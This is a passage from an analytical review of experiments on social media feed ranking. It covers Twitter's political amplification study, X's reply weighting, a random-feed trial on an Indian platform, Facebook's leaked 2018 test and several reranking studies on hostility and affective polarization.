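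When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users worldwide on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. The group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, and its members had never had a ranked feed. This is an advantage over Milli and colleagues' baseline, because ranking may have influenced whom the participants in that study followed.

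The researchers compared this group with a sample of 4 percent of other users. For any set of posts *T*, such as everything a party's legislators posted, they calculated

$$\text{amplification}(T) = \frac{\text{share of ranked group that saw } T}{\text{share of chronological group that saw } T} - 1$$

A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. An amplification of 0 percent means the posts reached equal shares of both groups, and 100 percent means ranking doubled their reach.

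The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, in some cases to more than three times the chronological level. The largest gap between left and right was in Canada, where ranking raised the Liberals' reach by 43 percent and the Conservatives' by 167 percent, a relative gain of 87 percent for the Conservatives (2.67 / 1.43 ≈ 1.87). In the United Kingdom, the increases were 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives, a relative gain of 30 percent. The mainstream right also had a significant advantage in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, but the difference in Germany was not significant.

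Ranking did not amplify individual politicians on the right significantly more than those on the left. This may differ from the result for parties because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in the same party have 100 readers each, none in common, and ranking doubles both audiences. If they gain different readers, the party's reach grows from 200 to 400. If they gain the same 100 readers, it grows only to 300. Each politician's amplification is 100 percent in both cases, but the party's is 100 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second.

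The researchers found no sign that ranking favored extreme parties. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the complaint that ranking tilted political exposure than to the complaint that it promoted extremism. It probably underestimates the tilt, because people in the chronological group still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had found and shared, which would make the two groups more alike.

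Outside researchers had no access to that group, so *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a browser extension to record what 463 volunteers saw. The study compared this with all posts from a large sample of the accounts the volunteers followed. The ranked feed overrepresented toxic and emotional posts, as in the American study. Among 33 center-right participants, ranking increased the visibility of accounts further to the right by 88 percent, though the interval ran from 31 to 168 percent. Participants on the left mostly saw more from accounts that agreed with them.

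Their data also confirm that Twitter's ranking holds back accounts that post constantly, which a chronological feed rewards. Accounts that averaged more than ten posts a day got 22 percent less visibility than their volume would have given them, while those with fewer than 1.4 posts a week got 162 percent more. But ranking also made attention more unequal. The busiest tenth of followed accounts wrote just over half of all the posts, while the tenth that ranking showed most supplied more than 70 percent of what participants saw from accounts they followed.

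### Values and replies on X

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), measured whether the values that posts expressed, such as tradition, caring or hedonism, matched the values that users said they held. It did not measure anger, although press coverage has presented it as proof that X shows people posts that make them angry.

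The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and collected posts from both their For You and Following feeds. A language model labeled each post for 19 values from a standard psychological scale. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. The baseline is the pool of posts that a chronological feed draws from. The study did not assign anyone to a chronological feed, and the analysis leaves out posts from accounts the users didn't follow.

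A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if they are in reverse order and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that ranking promoted. The mismatch with promoted values was worse for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a replication, the correlations were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

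Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Participants mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the correlation between Democrats' values and those in the posts they replied to was −0.07, perhaps because people reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the system counts an angry reply as interest, it will show the user more posts that provoke anger.

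This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. The researchers had only 961 labeled acts of engagement, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 percent of recorded engagement, which would be about 65 of those acts. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Stanford University's announcement, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), goes further than the paper in two places. It says that users engage more with content they disagree with, but users liked and reposted such content less, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies. It also says that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. Such a finding would be direct evidence that stronger optimization is worse for users, but the researchers observed X's ranking as it was in late 2024 and did not compare stronger and weaker versions.

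X has since changed how it treats replies. Responding to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to provoke). He said that a month earlier X had multiplied the reply score by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X has checked that figure. If it is roughly right, X removed most of the ragebait by changing one weight, while keeping the prediction model in place.

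### Which feed people say they prefer

More Americans prefer chronological feeds than algorithmic ones, by 46 to 26 percent, in a 2026 poll reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 44 percent prefer algorithmic feeds and 38 percent chronological ones. The poll doesn't show whether heavy use makes people like ranking or whether people who like ranking become heavy users. A company that weights opinions by hours of use will find more support for ranking than one that counts each person equally.

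People's behavior also appears to differ from what they say. Facebook users spent less time on the platform after they lost the ranked feed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for chronological order unless many people would rather use Facebook less.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* offers some support for that idea. In its experiment, people were more likely to choose recommendations based on what they actually wanted than ones based on what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. Yet they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again, reactions that engagement data would have missed.

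People's ideal feed may still not be chronological. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set the values they wanted their feeds to promote, the feeds were still ranked, but in an order uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged feeds as a whole, weighing the balance and diversity of perspectives. Asking about one post at a time, as Milli and colleagues did, could miss this, because someone might want each of ten political posts but not all ten in a row.

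### From a reaction to a lasting effect

Comparing ten posts from each feed probably understates how much ranking changes what people see, because users of ranked feeds tend to stay longer. On Facebook in 2020, they spent 27 percent more time than users of chronological feeds. If the same were true on Twitter, and both groups read at the same speed, users of ranked feeds would see about 50 percent more hostile political posts a day (1.27 × 44/37 ≈ 1.5). If both groups spent equal time, the difference would be only 20 percent. The comparison also misses any effect of ranking on whom people follow and what they post.

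However, greater exposure need not lead to lasting harm. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions within minutes, and say that the changes in feeling may not persist. Asking people after every political post how they now feel about the left and the right may also have inflated these changes by prompting people to notice them.

The best evidence on persistence comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on the same platform a few months later. Seven weeks of a ranked feed did not increase affective polarization, as it should have if the feed makes people feel a little worse about the other side every time they open it and these reactions build up.

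Feelings about the other party may fade before the next session, or people who already dislike that party may have little room to dislike it more. The ranking may also have changed between February and the summer. To find out, researchers would have to record people's reactions to posts and survey the same people weeks later, and neither team did both.

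## Feeds with random or unpersonalized content

In experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers replaced ranked feeds with much the same alternative, a list of recent posts mostly from accounts the user followed. The results could therefore depend on peculiarities of that list, such as its bias towards accounts that post constantly. Experiments with other replacements help to check this.

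In the largest of these experiments, an Indian platform showed users a nearly random selection of posts. These users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts in a month and spent 35 percent less time on the platform. But those who had previously seen the least toxic content saw more of it, and those with the strongest taste for it shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they still saw.

### A random feed on an Indian platform

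*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on a platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million monthly users. Kalra calls the platform "TipTop", a pseudonym, but it is probably ShareChat. Kalra's earlier slides, *Elections, Leader Identity and Hate Speech*, use ShareChat data and list algorithms as a subject of current and future work. They describe a platform of similar size, with the same direct link to WhatsApp and the same base of poorer urban and rural users.

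In February 2023, the platform replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random ones and kept 6 million others on the usual ranking as a control group. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so the experiment avoids the bias that can arise when people volunteer for research. Kalra analyzed the 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022, of whom 63,041 had the random feed. The treatment lasted until the end of 2023, but the published results cover only the first month.

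The registered plan for *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023) was to assign whole neighborhoods and villages to one feed or the other. The final experiment assigned individuals instead, so it cannot show what happens when neighbors and relatives lose their personalized feeds together.

The "random" feed was unpersonalized, but it still reflected what people in general engage with. The platform's model represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and each post's features as another list, and it recommends the posts that fit the user best. For people in the treatment group, the platform replaced each user's list of tastes with random numbers close to the average user's. They therefore got roughly what an average user would get, rather than an even draw from the 2 million Hindi posts that appear each day.

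Kalra counted a post as toxic if its text scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Perspective, a Google tool that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. This low threshold captures many kinds of rude posts. Kalra was mainly concerned with hatred of India's Muslim minority and repeated the analysis for toxic political posts, most of which are anti-Muslim.

### Who saw more and who saw less

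Kalra divided users into five groups by how toxic their feeds had been before the experiment. The table shows first-month results for the groups with the least and most toxic feeds, along with the overall average.

| Users | Toxic posts seen, personalized feed | Toxic posts seen, random feed | Change in all posts viewed | Change in toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 10 | 13 | No fall | No rise |
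| Most exposed fifth | 38 | About 19 | −23% | −34% |
| All | 19 | 14 | −14% | −20% |

A feed made for the average user moves everyone towards average exposure. Switching to one halved the number of toxic posts shown to the people who had been seeing the most, and raised it by 30 percent for those who had been seeing the least. Personalization had protected the second group, at least in the sense that it had learned to leave out posts they ignored. Turning it off reduced average exposure only because the most exposed users had been seeing so many toxic posts that their decrease outweighed the other group's increase.

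People viewed 27 percent fewer toxic posts on average, partly because they viewed 14 percent fewer posts overall and partly because those posts were about 15 percent less likely to be toxic (0.73 / 0.86 ≈ 0.85). The two changes contributed about equally. In the abstract of a later talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the fall mainly to reduced use by people with more interest in toxic posts. The 2025 figures for the fifth of users most exposed to toxic posts do not fit that explanation well, because this group viewed 23 percent fewer posts but 49 percent fewer toxic ones. For them, the lower share of toxic posts must have mattered more than the reduced use.

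Time on the platform fell proportionally more than the number of toxic posts people saw. The control group saw 19 toxic posts in about 7 hours, or 2.7 an hour, while people with the random feed saw 14 in about 4.5 hours, or 3.1 an hour. If the figures for time and views cover the same activity, people saw toxic posts at a slightly higher rate on the random feed than on the personalized one. Whether the random feed counts as an improvement depends on what people did with the time they saved.

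Use did not fall among the least exposed fifth of users, even though their feeds had changed substantially. Kalra suggests that many of them come for "good morning" greetings, which are very popular in India and hard to find in shareable form elsewhere. An average feed presumably still contained plenty of these greetings. The most exposed users were more interested in politics, which they could get from other apps.

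Their use may also have fallen partly because they saw fewer toxic posts, and not just because posts were matched to them less well. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks while leaving the platforms' ranking on, and people spent less time there.

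### How users made up for the change

Users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 percent fewer. Kalra rejects the hypothesis that users shared a fixed proportion of the toxic posts they saw (p = 0.002). The average ratio of toxic posts shared to toxic posts seen rose by 18 percent, with the largest increase among the most exposed fifth of users.

Searching explains very little of this. People with the random feed used search more, but posts found that way made up only 0.01 percent of views and 0.004 percent of shares. Instead, people chose differently among the posts the feed showed them.

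Kalra interprets the higher sharing rate as users seeking out what they like, but habit could also explain it. Someone who forwards one political insult a day to a family WhatsApp group might see five a day on a personalized feed and three on a random one. Their sharing rate would rise from 20 to 33 percent without any extra effort. Under either explanation, the supply of toxic posts has to shrink a lot before such a person shares fewer of them.

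The most exposed users also reported spending more time on other platforms, much as some Instagram users moved to TikTok and YouTube in 2020. Kalra has no record of what they saw there, so these users' total exposure to toxic posts may have fallen by much less than the 49 percent measured on the platform studied.

In a survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment, political attitudes did not differ detectably between the groups. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that followed accounts preserve a ranked feed's effect on opinions. But most users of the Indian platform follow hardly anyone, and the random feed did not depend on whom they followed, so followed accounts cannot be the only reason why removing a ranked feed has so little effect on opinions. However, the survey could rule out only differences of about 5 percentage points or more. When researchers switched ranking on for users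 of X, two of the shifts were 4.7 and 5.5 points, so this survey might have missed shifts of a similar size.

### Separating the feed's supply from the user's taste

A person might share toxic posts because the feed supplies them or because the person likes them, and a personalized feed makes the two hard to tell apart, since it supplies what people have liked before. Kalra uses a model to separate them. Let *p* be the proportion of toxic posts among a user's shares if only the user's own taste mattered, and *q* the proportion of toxic posts in the feed. The proportion the user actually shares is

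$$s = q^{\theta}\, p^{1-\theta}$$

where *θ* measures the feed's influence. If *θ* is 0, people share according to taste whatever they see. If it is 1, their shares mirror the feed. The idea behind the formula is that people want to express their own tastes but also to fit in, and they judge what is acceptable in their social group partly from what the feed shows them.

The random feed gave all treated users about the same proportion of toxic posts, so Kalra could not estimate *θ* just by comparing their feeds. Kalra instead used differences in how toxic their feeds had been beforehand. If feeds strongly influenced sharing, the users whose feeds had been most toxic should have changed their sharing the most, relative to the control group. They changed it only slightly more than others did, and the estimate of *θ* was 0.16 after a correction for measurement error.

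For example, if someone's taste and feed are both 10 percent toxic, halving the toxic proportion of the feed would lower the toxic proportion of their shares to 0.05^0.16 × 0.10^0.84, or about 9 percent. If their shares depended only on the feed, the proportion would fall to 5 percent.

The influence *θ* of 0.16 concerns only the mix of posts that a person shares, so it can be lower than the ratio in the main results, where the number of toxic shares fell by about three quarters as much as toxic views. The number of toxic shares also falls when people use the platform less. In the model, lower use accounts for about 55 percent of that fall.

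The model's most questionable assumption is that, before the experiment, each person had a fixed taste and the algorithm matched it exactly. Kalra derives the match from the platform's incentives, since people in the model view fewer posts when the feed departs from their taste. But if years of personalized recommendations had given someone a liking for toxic posts, that liking would be part of the person's own taste in the model. A low *θ* therefore shows that a month of different posts does little to change what people share, but not how they came to share it.

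"Taste" here also means what people do, which may not be what they want, as Milli and colleagues' results for political posts on Twitter suggest. An algorithm can closely match people's behavior and still show them posts they would prefer not to see.

Kalra also simulated feeds that were partly random. With 60 percent of the feed randomized, the most toxic users shared less toxic content mainly because the feed influenced them. At 80 percent and above, the reduction was larger but came mainly from people using the platform less. A platform that wanted to keep these users, and perhaps keep them from moving to a worse feed, would therefore do better to mix random and personalized posts than to drop personalization altogether.

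### Facebook's internal test in 2018

Facebook tried removing its feed ranking well before outside academics did. The evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. Kantrowitz's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021) reported on one of these documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main findings.

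In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05 percent of users, which would have been about a million people. These users spent more time scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting, and saw more ads, so Facebook earned more money from them. But their engagement fell significantly, and they hid 50 percent more posts. Content from groups rose to the top of the feed. Users also saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher noted that Facebook normally reduced the distribution of such posts "massively" because users complained about their quality.

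The findings about groups and public pages support others' explanations for the results of the 2020 experiment. They also show that an unranked feed can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Its contents depend on which posts the platform counts as eligible, and in 2018 these included strangers' posts that friends had commented on.

The increase in scrolling is harder to reconcile with other evidence. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes another leaked document, a May 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" when Facebook disables ranking. An internal report from 2014 also found that users spent less time in the feed and logged in less often, according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarizes Washington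 Post coverage. Time on Facebook also fell by about a fifth in 2020.

People may scroll for longer at first and then come back less often. Published accounts of the 2018 test do not give its length or any margins of error, so the test is weak evidence that removing ranking increases use. The findings about groups and hidden posts are more credible because they fit what happened in 2020.

The presentation also makes an argument about friends that others made about groups and pages in 2020. With ranking, adding a friend has almost no downside, the employee wrote, so people accumulate connections they care little about. On this view, an unranked feed looks worse in a short experiment than it would on a network that had never had ranking, because people there would have chosen their friends more carefully. Other employees disagreed with the presentation, and none of these experiments tests the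 idea.

### What takes the place of personalization

A platform can also keep its recommendation algorithm but withhold personal data from it. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that did this on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba, with a random subset of 555,800 customers (the figure is from the journal version). Recommendations became more concentrated on fewer products, and clicks, browsing and sales fell sharply. Large, well-known merchants lost little, while small niche ones lost the most, according to USC Marshall. Without data about the customer, an algorithm tends to recommend what is already popular.

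| Experiment | What replaced the personalized feed | Use | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Newest posts first | Time down 21% | Less incivility, more from untrustworthy sources |
| Facebook, 2018 | Almost unranked posts | More scrolling, less engagement | More from groups and unfollowed pages |
| Indian platform, 2023 | Posts for roughly average tastes | Time down 35% | 27% fewer toxic posts |
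| Alibaba | Recommendations without personal data | Fewer clicks and sales | More concentrated on popular products |

Engagement fell in all four, so the drop does not depend on chronological order. Adding personalization had the opposite effect in a trial with 7,750 students on an educational app. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* found that personalizing one section raised engagement by 60 percent in that section and by 14 percent across the app. The gains came mostly in students' first weeks.

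Hostile content also fell in both experiments that measured it. Its share of the Facebook feed fell by 43 percent in the 2020 experiment, and the number of hostile posts fell by 27 percent in the India experiment. The definitions of hostile content differ, but this is reasonable evidence that personalized ranking showed people more of it than either alternative did.

The other changes in content depended on what replaced the personalized feed. Kalra's random feed did not draw on groups and pages that people had joined, and Kalra did not measure misinformation, so there is no reason to expect that feed to show the increase in untrustworthy sources that Facebook users saw in 2020. The chronological feed on X showed posts with far fewer likes than the ranked feed did, because ordering by time ignores likes. Removing personal data on Alibaba instead favored popular products, because the algorithm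 still predicted what people would buy.

TikTok's alternative feed in Europe shows popular videos, so it is closer to the Alibaba treatment than to a chronological feed. If it works in a similar way, people who turn personalization off will see more of what is already popular, and small creators will lose the most. Any hostile videos that reach the popular list would also reach everyone who had opted out, including people whose personalized feeds had filtered out such videos.

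## Experiments that changed what the ranking aims at

Milli and colleagues could only simulate a feed that ranks posts towards a different target. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, three teams tested such feeds on real users of X, Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky. In the best known of these experiments, X users who saw fewer hostile political posts for a week felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt about two points colder.

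These experiments help separate two possible sources of harm, the strength of a feed's optimization and its target. They are good evidence that the target matters. They are weaker evidence that redirecting a ranked feed reduces polarization while switching ranking off does not. The largest experiment found an effect so small that the 2020 Facebook experiment could easily have missed one of that size.

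### Moving hostile posts down or adding more

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the For you feeds of 1,256 American X users without X's permission or help (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). The figures below come from their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

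Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it appeared on the screen. A small model picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 then checked each of them for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for partisan violence
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
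- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- biased judgment of politicized facts

A post that expressed at least four of these counted as what the researchers call antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, or "hostile" for short.

The team ran two experiments, each with its own control group whose feeds were unchanged. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down. Each post fell by its position times the number of attitudes it expressed times ten, so a post in third place with five of the attitudes dropped 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so many people would never have scrolled that far. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same politics. Both experiments lasted ten days, but the team spent the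 first three only recording people's normal feeds and feelings, so the changes lasted a week.

Moving hostile posts down the feed cut the number people saw by 91 percent, and inserting more raised it by 23 percent. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed, and rated the other party again the day after the experiment. The table shows differences from the control groups, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

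| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |
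| Calm and excitement, in the feed | No significant change | No significant change |
| All four emotions, afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

Each of the two later results for warmth barely passes the usual significance threshold, and such results often overstate the true effect. But the experiments had different participants and found effects of nearly equal size in opposite directions. If the true effects are equal and opposite, combining the results gives a shift of about 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8. There was no detectable difference between how Democrats and Republicans responded. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

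The researchers conclude that the changes in anger and sadness were probably short-lived. They may be right, but the final survey also asked a different question, which had people recall, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week. Their answers could easily miss a small change in how angry they felt at a given moment.

The two treatments differed much more in size than in effect. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so one experiment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the other added about 4. Based on the point estimates, each added post had more than four times the effect of each removed one. This may be because the added posts came from the 100 most hostile available, but the intervals are wide enough that the effect per post could have been the same. These results fit Nyhan and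 colleagues' warning that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, but they are too imprecise to confirm the warning.

### Five new rankings for six months

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether the effect lasts or whether it depends on one definition of hostility. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. Their extension changed Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Three of the rankings came from a competition in which researchers submitted designs to a panel of experts, and the team chose the other two.

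| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
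| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The team had decided in advance to combine the five. Together they narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100. People felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, which not everyone will count as a benefit.

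Stray and colleagues put the normal growth of this gap at 0.6 points a year, so they describe the effect as reversing about two and a half years of polarization. The effect looks smaller in standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues cite growth of 0.021 a year, and at that rate a fall of 0.027 undoes about 1.3 years. The two figures differ partly because the index also includes how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The same doubt applies to Piccardi and colleagues' comparison of their effect with three years of national change. That comparison would also miss any change in feelings towards people's own party, because they measured only feelings towards the other party afterwards.

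Of ten main outcomes, only polarization, time on the platforms and the quality of people's experiences changed significantly. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. News knowledge did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

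The team also put a short survey in people's feeds once a week and detected no change in feelings towards the other party or in anger, sadness and disgust. These findings did not repeat the clearest results from X, but they are not strong evidence against them, because few people answered and because Piccardi and colleagues had placed their questions on X right where a hostile post had been or would have been.

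The polarization result is fragile. If ten independent outcomes had no true effects, the chance that at least one would pass the 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. All five rankings had estimates in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because the team compared them all with one control group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably did not bias the comparison much, but it left the team with far fewer answers than it had planned for. The main reason to believe the result is that the experiment on X had already found a shift in the same direction.

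### The cost in engagement

In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues with 742 participants, people spent less time on the platforms when an extension hid toxic posts from them. Those posts made up about 6.6 percent of the content. The result suggests that adopting a better target might drive people away, which would give a platform little reason to do it.

*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), by one of the researchers, reports two further findings. Participants replaced part of the lost time with time on other platforms, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. If toxicity is contagious in this way, a platform that hid it from everyone would reduce it by more than an experiment on individuals can measure. The platform would still lose engagement, and its competitors would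 gain some of the lost time.

Moving hostile posts down on X had no statistically significant effect on use. People with fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group, and their time on the site and rate of posting did not measurably change. In the other experiment, people with more hostile posts opened it 1.53 times, compared with 1.65. But the study could have missed effects that a company would care about. People with fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 percent of the posts they saw instead of 4.96 percent, a fall of 16 percent. With more hostile posts, the rate rose from 4.48 to 5.46 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a report on the final version of the paper, says people with fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A small drop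 in engagement therefore seems more likely than no drop.

In the six-month experiment, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, a net decrease of about 15 seconds. The increase on X is hard to explain if X's ranking already kept people there for as long as possible. But these numbers cover only desktop browsers, and people may have used their phones more or less in response.

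Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this came from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064), which both put posts from strangers into people's feeds. The ranking that only reordered posts and moved toxic ones down reduced polarization by about as much as Add News, without a significant drop in reported experience. People may be less annoyed when a feed demotes posts they dislike than when it inserts posts researchers think they should read.

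### Removing ranking compared with redirecting it

Piccardi and colleagues suggest that chronological feeds produce mixed results because they change more of the feed at once. The 2020 Facebook experiment fits this description, since chronological order reduced incivility but increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources. If both uncivil and unreliable posts make people dislike the other party, the two changes could have offset each other. Moving only hostile posts down the feed avoids this problem.

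Offsetting is plausible but untested, and a simpler explanation may be enough. Uncivil posts made up 3.2 percent of the Facebook feed, and the chronological feed cut them by 43 percent, or 1.4 percentage points. Hostile posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants on X saw, and that experiment cut them by 91 percent, or 9.7 points, seven times as much. The definitions differ, but if the effect on feelings is proportional to the amount removed, the chronological feed would have warmed people's feelings by about 2.1 / 7 = 0.3 points. The Facebook experiment was not precise enough to detect an effect that small, even if other posts did nothing to offset it.

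The studies also differ in other ways that could explain the contrast:

- **When people answered.** Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people a day after a one-week treatment, while the Facebook surveys came after people had spent weeks with a new feed. Some of the effect may fade as people get used to the change. The six-month experiment is evidence against complete fading, because its effect was still there months later.
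- **Who took part.** The experiment on X admitted only Democrats and Republicans, and excluded the quarter of candidates with the least political feeds. Political posts made up 32 percent of what participants saw, compared with 13.5 percent on Facebook. A sample like this should respond more strongly, and the average user of X would probably respond less.
- **The platform.** X is more political than Facebook, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When Gauthier and colleagues switched ranking on or off for X users, affective polarization stayed the same in both cases.
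- **The year.** Their experiment took place in 2023, and Piccardi and colleagues' in the summer of an election year, when hostile posts may have been more common or more upsetting. Neither study can rule this out.

An experiment that tests both changes on the same platform at the same time avoids most of these problems. Northwestern University announced a Bluesky experiment that did this by randomly assigning 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The last feed demoted people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

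Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. It also made people underestimate how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-ranked one and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. None of the feeds significantly changed people's own posting, liking or sharing, which is some evidence against the contagion that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found.

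On Bluesky, removing engagement ranking and changing what it aims at both reduced exposure to contentious posts, and the university's announcement reports no clear advantage for either. The survey results it describes are about how people saw others, so they do not show which change would do more to improve people's own feelings about the other party.

The larger experiments do not settle the question either. In the six-month experiment, affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.027 standard deviations. In the Facebook experiment, the estimated change was 0.00, with a margin of 0.03. Both estimates have standard errors of around 0.015, so the difference between them is about 1.3 times its own standard error. Redirecting the ranking may well work better than removing it, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

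The evidence that a feed's target matters is stronger, and it comes mainly from the two experiments on X. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain that a browser extension usually works with posts the platform has already selected. X's engagement model therefore kept running in both experiments, and the extension added a second round of selection. Participants' feelings improved when the extension selected against hostile posts and worsened when it favored them. If strong optimization were harmful whatever its target, the extra selection should have made feelings worse in both experiments.

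None of the teams varied the strength of optimization while keeping the target the same, which they could have done by having an engagement model choose from fewer posts. These experiments are therefore no evidence against the idea that a weaker engagement feed might also be less harmful.

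## What changes when a whole platform drops ranking

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of a platform's users. The largest, in India, gave a random feed to about 1 percent of users. Nearly everyone else kept a ranked feed, so people who write posts still had good reason to write what ranking promotes. They might write differently if a whole platform dropped ranking, but no experiment has measured this.

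A platform that dropped ranking for everyone could turn out better or worse than the experiments suggest. In two simulations, attention spread more evenly across accounts, but extreme users gained influence in one of them, and neither accounted for people changing what they write to suit the new feed. The closest real-world test is Twitter's adoption of ranking in 2016, but too many other events happened around the same time to isolate its effect.

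### What an experiment on a few users leaves out

Suppose 20 percent of the posts people write on a platform are provocative, and ranking raises their share of what people see to 40 percent. Researchers then give a few users a chronological feed. If these users follow a typical mix of accounts, they see posts in the same proportions as people write them, so the provocative share of their feeds falls to 20 percent.

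If everyone gets a chronological feed, provocative posts lose their extra reach, and some people who wrote them for that reach stop writing them. If such posts fall to 10 percent of what people write, they also fall to 10 percent of what people see. The full reduction is then 30 percentage points, but the experiment found only 20 of those.

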